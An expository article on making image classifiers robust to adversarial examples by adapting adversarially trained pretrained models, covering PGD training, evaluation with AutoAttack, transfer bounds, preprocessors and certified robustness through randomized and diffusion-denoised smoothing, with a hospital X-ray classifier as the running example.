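# Building robust classifiers by adapting a trusted pretrained model

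## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and pretrained models

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can often make the classifier choose the wrong class. One of the most reliable defences is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on pictures altered in this way. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and developers normally repeat it for every new task. One proposal is to adversarially train a large general-purpose model once, then adapt it to each task with little further computation.

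A hospital might want a classifier for one kind of fracture but have only 800 labelled X-rays. Its staff worry about tampering, because an image showing a fracture can support an insurance claim. That is very little data for training a modern network from scratch, and the hospital cannot afford to do so adversarially. It can, however, download a model that another organisation trained on millions of photographs and fit a small final layer to its own X-rays. If the downloaded model resists tampering and the fracture classifier inherits that resistance, the hospital gets a robust classifier for close to the price of an ordinary one, though the second condition is the harder one to meet. A factory that inspects turbine blades with a few hundred pictures of cracks is in a similar position. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, gives medical imaging and aerospace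 as examples of fields where training data are scarce.

### What the attacker may do

Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for an image with an imperceptible change that alters a network's prediction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more broadly, for any input designed to make a machine learning system err. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the use of such inputs an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a classifier that is already trained and running.

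In symbols, let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input that it correctly assigns to class $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|$. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store 256 levels of brightness per colour channel, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. The common choices are 4/255 and 8/255, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025). The $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, instead lets the attacker concentrate the whole permitted change in a few pixels.

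*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score $w^\top x$ to explain why a change of eight levels out of 256 can matter. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$. An attacker who sets $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ moves every input in the direction that raises the score, for a total rise of $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with $m=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=4/255$ the score moves by about 24. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are about equally large, it typically moves the score by 0.06, so a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail against an attacker.

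The radius is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. At the hospital, perhaps the only error that matters is reporting a healthy bone as broken. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. This advice is especially relevant when the hospital builds on a public model, because the attacker can download most of the classifier.

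A claim of robustness holds only within its threat model, and one that allows only small norm-bounded changes is narrow. An attacker who writes malware, for example, can change the program in any way that keeps it harmful. Carlini and colleagues defend the norm-bounded setting as a necessary test, because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing it guarantees little about how the classifier will do against them.

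### The training objective and its cost

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, the loss being a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two players:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

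In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the worst permitted change to each image, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters for which even that change does little harm. If the developer could drive the expression to nearly zero, hardly any permitted change to an image from the distribution $\mathcal D$ would fool the classifier. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack.

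The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the permitted distance of the image and then repeats one move $K$ times:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack moves each pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs with a radius of eight levels, a step of two and $K=7$, so a pixel with an original brightness of 100 may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the attack starts this pixel at 105 and the loss rises with brightness. One step takes it to 107, the next to 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless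 changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of its gradient.

After the last step, the developer updates $\theta$ on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, supports this shortcut. For smooth functions, the loss gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem motivates the procedure but does not strictly apply to it.

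The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, perturbs an image in a single step, $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. It is exact for a linear two-class model but crude for a deep network, whose gradient may change direction after a short move. A network trained against FGSM can learn to resist the narrow set of images that one step produces but remain vulnerable to attacks that take several. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, call this catastrophic overfitting. Their version of FGSM training starts each attack from a random point rather than from the image itself.

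A single-step attack is appealing because it takes less computation. An ordinary update needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. PGD needs $K$ pairs of passes to build the altered images and another to update the parameters, so the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts its computation at $K+1$ times that of ordinary training. That is eight times for $K=7$, eleven for $K=10$, and two for FGSM. The attack steps must run in sequence because each starts where the previous one ended. The developer also cannot reuse the altered images, because they are the worst cases for the current parameters, which change at every update. The early efforts to scale PGD training to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, used computing clusters that *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes as far beyond most organisations' reach. Once trained, the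 classifier takes no more computation to run than any other.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack the tester tried. Any adversarial example an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. A weak attack misses more of them and sets that limit too high.

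PGD itself can be a weak attack. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the class scores by a thousand. The classifier's decisions would stay the same, so its adversarial examples would remain, but PGD would stop finding them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) describes ways around it.

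Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these keeps the cross-entropy, and the other uses a variant of a new loss. For an image that the classifier still gets right, the basic form of that loss is

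$$-\,\frac{s_1-s_2}{s_1-s_3},$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three highest class scores in descending order. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves this ratio unchanged, so that trick no longer works. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all, which lets it get past many kinds of masking.

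Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Carlini and colleagues go further and ask for an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence by someone who has studied how it works. The hospital's tester has to attack the finished fracture classifier, including its final layer, because the downloaded model's score on its original classes was measured on a different classifier.

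### Ways of adapting a model

A classifier that reuses a general model has two parts, $f(x)=h(g(x))$. The base model $g$ turns the image into a representation, a vector of, for example, 2,048 features. The head $h$ turns the representation into class scores and is usually linear, $h(v)=Wv+b$. A common mid-sized base model has about 25 million parameters, while a linear head that separates two classes using 2,048 features has 4,098.

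Linear probing trains the head and leaves the base model unchanged. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) calls this fixed-feature transfer. Training doesn't change the representation of any image, so this is the easiest case to reason about. But a robust base model doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because a head with large weights can turn a small shift in the representation into a large shift in the scores.

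Full fine-tuning continues training on the new task and changes every parameter in both parts. It can fit tasks that the original features suit badly, but it can also undo the robustness gained from adversarial training, since an ordinary loss on unaltered images does not reward resistance to attack.

Partial updates lie between these. One kind inserts small new layers, called adapters, into each block of the base model and trains them while the original layers stay fixed, as in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021). Another kind, the low-rank update, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trained product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0+BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, the developer trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Both kinds can still change the representation, because the additions alter what the layers compute.

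In-context learning changes no parameters. The user puts a few labelled examples into the input next to the new case, and the model, typically a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), infers the task from them. Different examples produce a different decision rule, even though the parameters stay fixed.

For every method except in-context learning, the developer must also choose what data to train on. Clean adaptation uses only ordinary examples. Adversarial fine-tuning runs an attack on every batch from the new task, which brings back the factor of $K+1$, though usually over a much shorter training run. The saving the hospital hopes for is largest with clean adaptation.

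### The proposal, and what "trusted" could mean

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) describes the general proposal. A developer adversarially trains a model once, during pretraining, and users then adapt it to their own tasks with lightweight methods and no further adversarial training. The developer, typically a large organisation, could recover the expense by licensing the model.

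Suppose ordinary pretraining takes compute $C$ and ordinary training on one task takes $c$. With $K$ attack steps, adversarial pretraining takes an extra $KC$, and each task that can then skip adversarial training saves $Kc$. The savings match the extra compute after about $C/c$ tasks share the model, regardless of $K$. This estimate assumes that robustness survives clean adaptation.

"Trusted universal model" is a description of this idea, and the literature uses other names. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, use the term "universally robust foundation models" for models that adapt robustly to many tasks with only light tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) uses "persistent robustness" for a similar aim, but there the defender does not control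 pretraining and hardens a model that has already been released. The older phrase "robust transfer learning" has been used in two ways. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), it means transferring robustness to a new task without adversarial training on that task, while Zhao (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, uses nearly the same phrase for fine-tuning that is itself adversarial.

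The word "trusted" leaves more unstated than "universal" does. The survey *Trustworthy Transfer Learning* (Wu and He, 2025) treats trust as a relation between someone and the thing they rely on, which raises the question of what the hospital is relying on.

A classifier adapted from a trusted pretrained model may be relying on the base model's resistance to a stated attack. That resistance can be measured for a given norm and radius, but testing a model at 4/255 does not guarantee robustness at 8/255.

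A classifier adapted from a pretrained model may also depend on that model having no planted flaw. Someone who controls the training data or the parameters can install a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern that only they know. NIST warns that exposure to such attacks grows as organisations rely more on pretrained models. Tests of robust accuracy can miss a backdoor because a trigger such as a visible sticker changes the input by much more than the permitted radius.

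The hospital is also relying on this resistance surviving adaptation, so that the fracture classifier resists attacks on X-rays as the base model did on everyday photographs. It needs all of these properties, and a model can easily have some without the others. A model from a careful laboratory may contain no backdoor and still have no resistance to attack, and a highly resistant model may lose its resistance in an afternoon of fine-tuning.

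None of them covers a new scanner that produces slightly darker images. That change isn't designed to cause errors, and it may be far larger than an attacker is allowed to make, such as thirty levels on every pixel against a limit of eight. Other natural corruptions include blur, sensor noise and compression artifacts. Testers usually measure average accuracy over such corruptions, whereas an attack searches for the worst case within a small region. A classifier that withstands every change within the attacker's radius will also withstand random noise within it, but may still fail on the darker X-rays. Domain adaptation, which carries a classifier from one source of data to another, such as a second hospital's scanner, addresses these natural shifts, and resistance to attack is a separate requirement.

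## Guarantees for a classifier built on a fixed model

With linear probing, a tampered X-ray shifts the representation by the same amount whichever head the hospital fits, and the fracture classifier changes its answer only if the shift makes the head score a different class highest. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this in two theorems, one that bounds the loss and one that gives a test for single images. Both apply to a linear head on any base model, however that model was trained.

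### From the representation to the class scores

The theorems start from how far an attacker can move the representation. For $n$ images, the sensitivity score is the average of the largest possible shifts:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

No labels appear in this formula. Let $\mathcal L$ be the classifier's average loss on the new task and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ its average loss when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. The loss bound states that, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

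$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal L\;\le\;C\,\|W\|\,S\;+\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

$C$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit change in the class scores. $B$ is the largest value the loss can take. For cross-entropy, $C$ is 2 and $\|W\|$ is the length of the longest row of the head's weight matrix, which has one row per class.

To prove the bound, suppose an attack moves the representation by a vector $v$. The score of class $j$ then changes by $w_j^\top v$, where $w_j$ is that class's row of weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most $\|w_j\|\,\|v\|$. If no score changes by more than $t$, the cross-entropy changes by at most $2t$, because at worst the correct score falls by $t$ while all the others rise by $t$. The attack that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the representation furthest, but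 the bound still holds if we replace $\|v\|$ with the largest distance any attack can move the representation. Averaging over the images gives $C\|W\|S$.

The remaining term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for testing only $n$ images. If the loss never exceeds 5 and the hospital holds back 100 X-rays, this term is 0.68 at 95% confidence. The hospital must not use those X-rays to fit the head, because the inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the sample.

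The loss bound concerns averages, whereas the hospital may want to know about one particular X-ray. Let $s_j$ be the score of class $j$ and $y$ the class the classifier predicts. By the margin test, no permitted change to the image can alter the prediction if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;<\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}.$$

To change the prediction from $y$ to $j$, an attacker has to close the gap $s_y-s_j$. A shift $v$ changes that gap by $(w_y-w_j)^\top v$, whose absolute value is at most $\|w_y-w_j\|\,\|v\|$ by Cauchy–Schwarz. The attack therefore fails if $\|v\| < (s_y-s_j)/\|w_y-w_j\|$. The test uses the minimum of this ratio over all $j \neq y$, which corresponds to the class that is easiest to reach.

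Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a score of 2.0 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "fractured", and the two rows of weights differ by a vector of norm 3. The margin is $1.5/3=0.5$. A shift of 0.4 can close at most 1.2 of the gap, so it cannot change the answer. A shift of 0.6 could close 1.8 and flip the answer, but only if it points close to the direction of the weight difference. At 60 degrees to that direction, it closes 0.9. The test therefore leaves a shift of 0.6 undecided. If we add a third class, "poor image", with a score of 0.2 and a weight difference of norm 6, its margin is 0.3. The shift of 0.4 is then undecided too, even though "poor image" has the lowest score.

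### What the scores look like in practice

Nern and colleagues tested this on two public base models that other researchers had trained adversarially, one on CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. They fitted linear heads for three new tasks: CIFAR-10 (similar photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (28-by-28-pixel grey images of clothing) and Intel Image (scenes such as forests and glaciers). The attacks had a radius of 8/255 on the CIFAR-100 base but only 1/255 on the ImageNet base, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

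| Base model | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images passing the margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
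| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Every image that passed the margin test withstood the attack. This is unsurprising, since the theorem guarantees it whenever the tester knows the true largest shift. Nern and colleagues estimated that shift with 20 steps of PGD, which can only underestimate it, so an image might pass with the estimate and fail with the true value. With this estimate, the test provides good evidence of robustness but not a certificate.

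The test also misses most of the robustness. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 base, 42.2% of images withstood the attack, but 13.4% passed the test (an appendix gives 11.3% for the same case). The loss bound is even looser. In the same case, $C\|W\|S$ is $2\times4.4\times0.98$, or about 8.6, while the attack raised the cross-entropy by 0.74. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a limit of 8.6 on the increase rules out almost nothing. Across the six cases, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

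Much of the slack comes from Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the effect of every shift by that of an equally large shift in the most damaging direction. A representation may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the output of a ten-class head depends on at most ten independent directions. The attack used to compute the sensitivity score looks for the largest shift in the representation, which may be in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output.

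The loss bound is also a reason to keep the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights on CIFAR-10, the weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the attack's effect on the loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller loss gap doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust. Halving every weight halves all the scores and the bound, but changes no decisions on clean or attacked images. The margin test avoids this problem because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

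### Predicting robustness before there are labels

The sensitivity score is more useful in practice as an early warning. The hospital could attack the representations of a set of unlabelled X-rays and compare the average shift with the shift on images like those the base model was trained on. The ImageNet base model scored 1.27 on ImageNet. It scored 2.75 on Intel Image, where the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy under attack, and 15.7 and 53.2 on the other two tasks, where accuracy collapsed. Clean accuracy was about 90% on all three tasks, so it would not have revealed the difference.

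Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to unfamiliar data. The images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are tiny, and enlarging them to the 256 by 256 pixels that the ImageNet model takes makes them unlike real photographs. They also corrupted CIFAR-100 images and ran them through the CIFAR-100 base model. As zoom blur became more severe, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

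The score predicts robust accuracy only coarsely. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures to only 128 by 128 pixels raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%, but the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. Scores also can't be meaningfully compared between base models, because doubling all of a model's features doubles its score, yet a head with half the weights then makes the same decisions. The prediction applies only to linear probing, since fine-tuning changes the representation that the score measures.

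The comparison is cleaner within a single architecture. Nern and colleagues trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple shapes, once ordinarily and once adversarially, and kept an untrained copy. At a radius of 16/255, the untrained network scored 29.3, the ordinarily trained one 23.8 and the adversarially trained one 2.3. They then fitted linear heads to predict each shape's size, orientation and position. Attacks raised the error, divided by the norm of the head's weights, by 1.2 to 3.3 on the ordinarily trained network and by at most 0.1 on the adversarially trained one.

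### A bound from contrastive learning, and a preprocessor

If a small shift in the representation is what matters, developers could train for it directly, and they could do so without labels. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model*, base their method on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give two versions of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. In the adversarial form, one of the two versions is an attacked copy. Let $c_0$ be the cosine similarity between the representations of an image and its attacked copy, and $c_1,\dots,c_M$ the similarities between that image and $M$ others. The adversarial contrastive loss is

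$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb E\left[-\log\frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{\sum_{k=0}^{M}e^{c_k/\tau}}\right],$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Liu and colleagues show that the loss on a new task satisfies

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\mathcal L+K\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}}\big)} ,$$

where $K$ is the most the task's loss can change per unit of movement in the representation.

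As in the loss bound above, the attack raises the loss by at most $K$ times the distance it moves the representation. For representations of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2c_0$, so it is enough to show that $c_0$ is large. The definition of the contrastive loss gives the average $c_0$ as $\tau$ times the average logarithm of the denominator, minus $\tau L_{\text{con}}$. That logarithm averages at least $\ln(M+1)$ if the similarities are not negative on average. The result follows from substituting this in, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

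With $\tau=0.5$ and 100 comparison images whose representations are all at right angles to the original, an attack that lowers $c_0$ to 0.8 moves the representation by 0.63, and the bound allows for 0.66. Even if an attack doesn't move the representation, the bound on the increase in loss is $0.25K$, so it never reaches zero. Liu and colleagues also give a simpler version, in which the increase in loss is at most a constant times $L_{\text{con}}$, but their proof assumes the link between distance and contrastive loss in a step they call informal.

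The harder problem is the size of $K$. In their system, an ordinary base model sits between the encoder and the final answer, so $K$ includes that model's sensitivity to its input. Their estimate of $K$ leaves out how steeply the base model's probabilities can change with the image, and that steepness makes adversarial examples possible in a model without adversarial training. The theorem gives a reason to train for low contrastive loss, but it doesn't give a number that a hospital could rely on.

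The resulting system is a preprocessor called CRoPD, in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder redraws it. The developer trains both on unlabelled images from the new task, using one loss that rewards faithful redrawing and the adversarial contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to represent attacked and clean copies similarly. Single-step FGSM generates the attacked copies. The fixed base model then receives the redrawn image, and the developer fits a linear head with ordinary examples. The adversarial training involves only the preprocessor, which has 18 million parameters for small images and 83 million for larger ones. The base model, a vision transformer, has 300 million.

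On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, PGD with 20 steps cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 1.2%. With the preprocessor, accuracy was 79.3% on clean images and 40.3% under the same attack. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, the preprocessor lowered clean accuracy from 96.9% to 83.8% and raised accuracy under PGD from 21.6% to 54.8%.

Liu and colleagues also report AutoAttack results, and these fit oddly with the others. On CIFAR-10 the protected classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.1%, 26 points higher than under plain PGD, although AutoAttack ought to be the harder test. On CIFAR-100 the order reverses, with 56.6% under PGD and 18.3% under AutoAttack. Any successful attack counts, so the lower figure is the one to believe in each case. On CIFAR-100 that leaves no advantage over a preprocessor trained only to redraw images, which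 scored 18.5%. *(For this dataset they had first fine-tuned the base model with ordinary training.)*

Training the preprocessor and head saves a moderate amount of computation. It took 8.0 hours for CIFAR-100 and 11.3 for ImageNette, against 19.6 and 22.3 hours for adversarially fine-tuning the whole base model. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for the hospital. Accuracy under PGD was 40.3% with the full CIFAR-10 training set, 14.3% with half of it, and 8.4% with a tenth, which is still 5,000 pictures. Borrowing a preprocessor from a related task is an alternative, but the results depend heavily on the direction of transfer. A preprocessor trained on CIFAR-10 gave 55.2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, while one trained on CIFAR-100 gave only 10.8% on CIFAR-10.

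### Certifying any classifier with random noise

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the classifier's answer. Computing one directly for a large network is usually infeasible, because nobody can work out exactly how far the network's representation or scores might move. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. The smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on many copies of the image, each with its own random Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer.

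Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, $p_A$ the probability that the original classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change under any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

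$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and $R$ is about 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst classifier that fits the evidence. Suppose there are two classes and the tester knows only that 90% of noisy copies get answer A. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, every noisy copy shifts by $\delta$ too. Among all classifiers that answer A on 90% of the original copies, the one least likely to answer A after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It answers A on the shifted copies with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.5 gives $\Phi(0.28)$, or 61%, so A still wins the vote.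 A shift of 0.7 gives 45%, so A could lose. The probability reaches 50% at a shift of 0.64, which is the guaranteed radius. Because a classifier this bad could exist, they also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

Nothing in the argument depends on what the classifier is or how anyone trained it. The hospital could smooth its fracture classifier, base model and head together, and every certificate would be valid. Weakness in the base model shows up as a small radius or as no certificate at all, which is much better than a robust classifier that has silently stopped being robust. (The certificate covers only the stability of the answer, and a wrong answer can be stable too.)

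The certified changes are small, though. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel value, or of 8 levels to each of a thousand values. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 can make a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.1. A certificate for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers an attacker who changes every value by up to a third of one level. So smoothing at these radii gives a firm guarantee, but only against changes with a much smaller $\ell_2$ norm than those adversarial training usually addresses.

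Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly either, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. It then sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, and abstains if $p_A$ might be below one half. Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds. A plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of images, and an attacker can make it abstain more often.

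### Putting a pretrained denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so $p_A$ is low and any certificate has a small radius. To fix this, Cohen and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy images. It reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that it classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. But this method requires special training for each classifier, which a shared base model is meant to avoid.

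*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy, so the classifier receives something close to a normal picture. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is far easier than removing an attacker's changes.

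Adding a denoiser to an ordinary ImageNet classifier raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's decision as well as the image's appearance, which requires gradients from the classifier. When they had no access to the classifier's parameters, they used other classifiers as stand-ins and still reached 31%. They applied the same method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. In their comparison, a classifier that was itself trained on noisy images did better, reaching 52%.

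Two years later, better denoisers had removed that disadvantage at small radii. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it, and during training it learns to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, trained neither any further, and certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The best earlier result by any method was 57%. The only adjustment was to find the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$.

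The denoiser ran once per noisy copy instead of through its usual sequence of steps. The full sequence produces sharper images, but it adds details that were not in the original, and the classifier makes more mistakes on these images. When the noise is heavy, even a single step causes this problem. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 13.1%, about 7 percentage points below the best methods of the time.

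For a new task, the denoiser has to work well on that kind of image. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs may redraw an X-ray badly and blur away a hairline fracture. The certificates would remain valid, but they would be few, and some might certify the wrong label, such as "healthy" for a broken bone. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) addresses this by adapting the denoiser to the task with a few synthetic pictures from a text-to-image model. This raised the provable robustness of several classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, without using any training data. It is a fairly direct form of certified transfer, since one denoiser and one base model serve several tasks. Whether it would work for fractures depends on how well the text-to-image model draws them.

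### Recent certified results and their running cost

Recent gains have come partly from fine-tuning the classifier instead of keeping it fixed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses the effect of the denoiser's errors on the classifier. If the true noise is $\sigma\epsilon$ and the model estimates it as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$, the denoised picture is $x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$, so the classifier's input contains the denoiser's error. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that produces especially confusing denoised pictures and fine-tune the classifier on those.

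| ImageNet certified accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier left unchanged | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned on random denoised pictures | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned on the most confusing ones | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

At radius 0.5, the unchanged classifier scores 9 points lower here than in Carlini and colleagues' work, where the classifier had 305 million parameters instead of 87 million. At the larger radii in the table, the two score about the same. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage has a standard error of four or five points. The improvement over an unchanged classifier is probably real, but the 6-point difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning at radius 0.5 is less certain. Fine-tuning also requires a separate run for each new classifier, which removes part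 of the original saving.

Using more computation for denoising has mixed effects. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested methods with several denoising steps and found that the extra randomness in each step lowers clean accuracy. Taking a vote over five denoised versions raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further. Carlini and colleagues got better results with a sampler that adds no randomness. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy instead of one.

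That multiplier matters because certification is already slow without it. With small CIFAR-10 pictures, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies a second on an A100 graphics processor, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet they used 10,000 copies and report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. If this is the time for one noisy copy, a certificate takes about four hours, and if it is the time for a whole batch, about eight minutes. A hospital that certifies only the X-rays behind disputed insurance claims might accept either time, but both are too long for a service that classifies millions of pictures a day.

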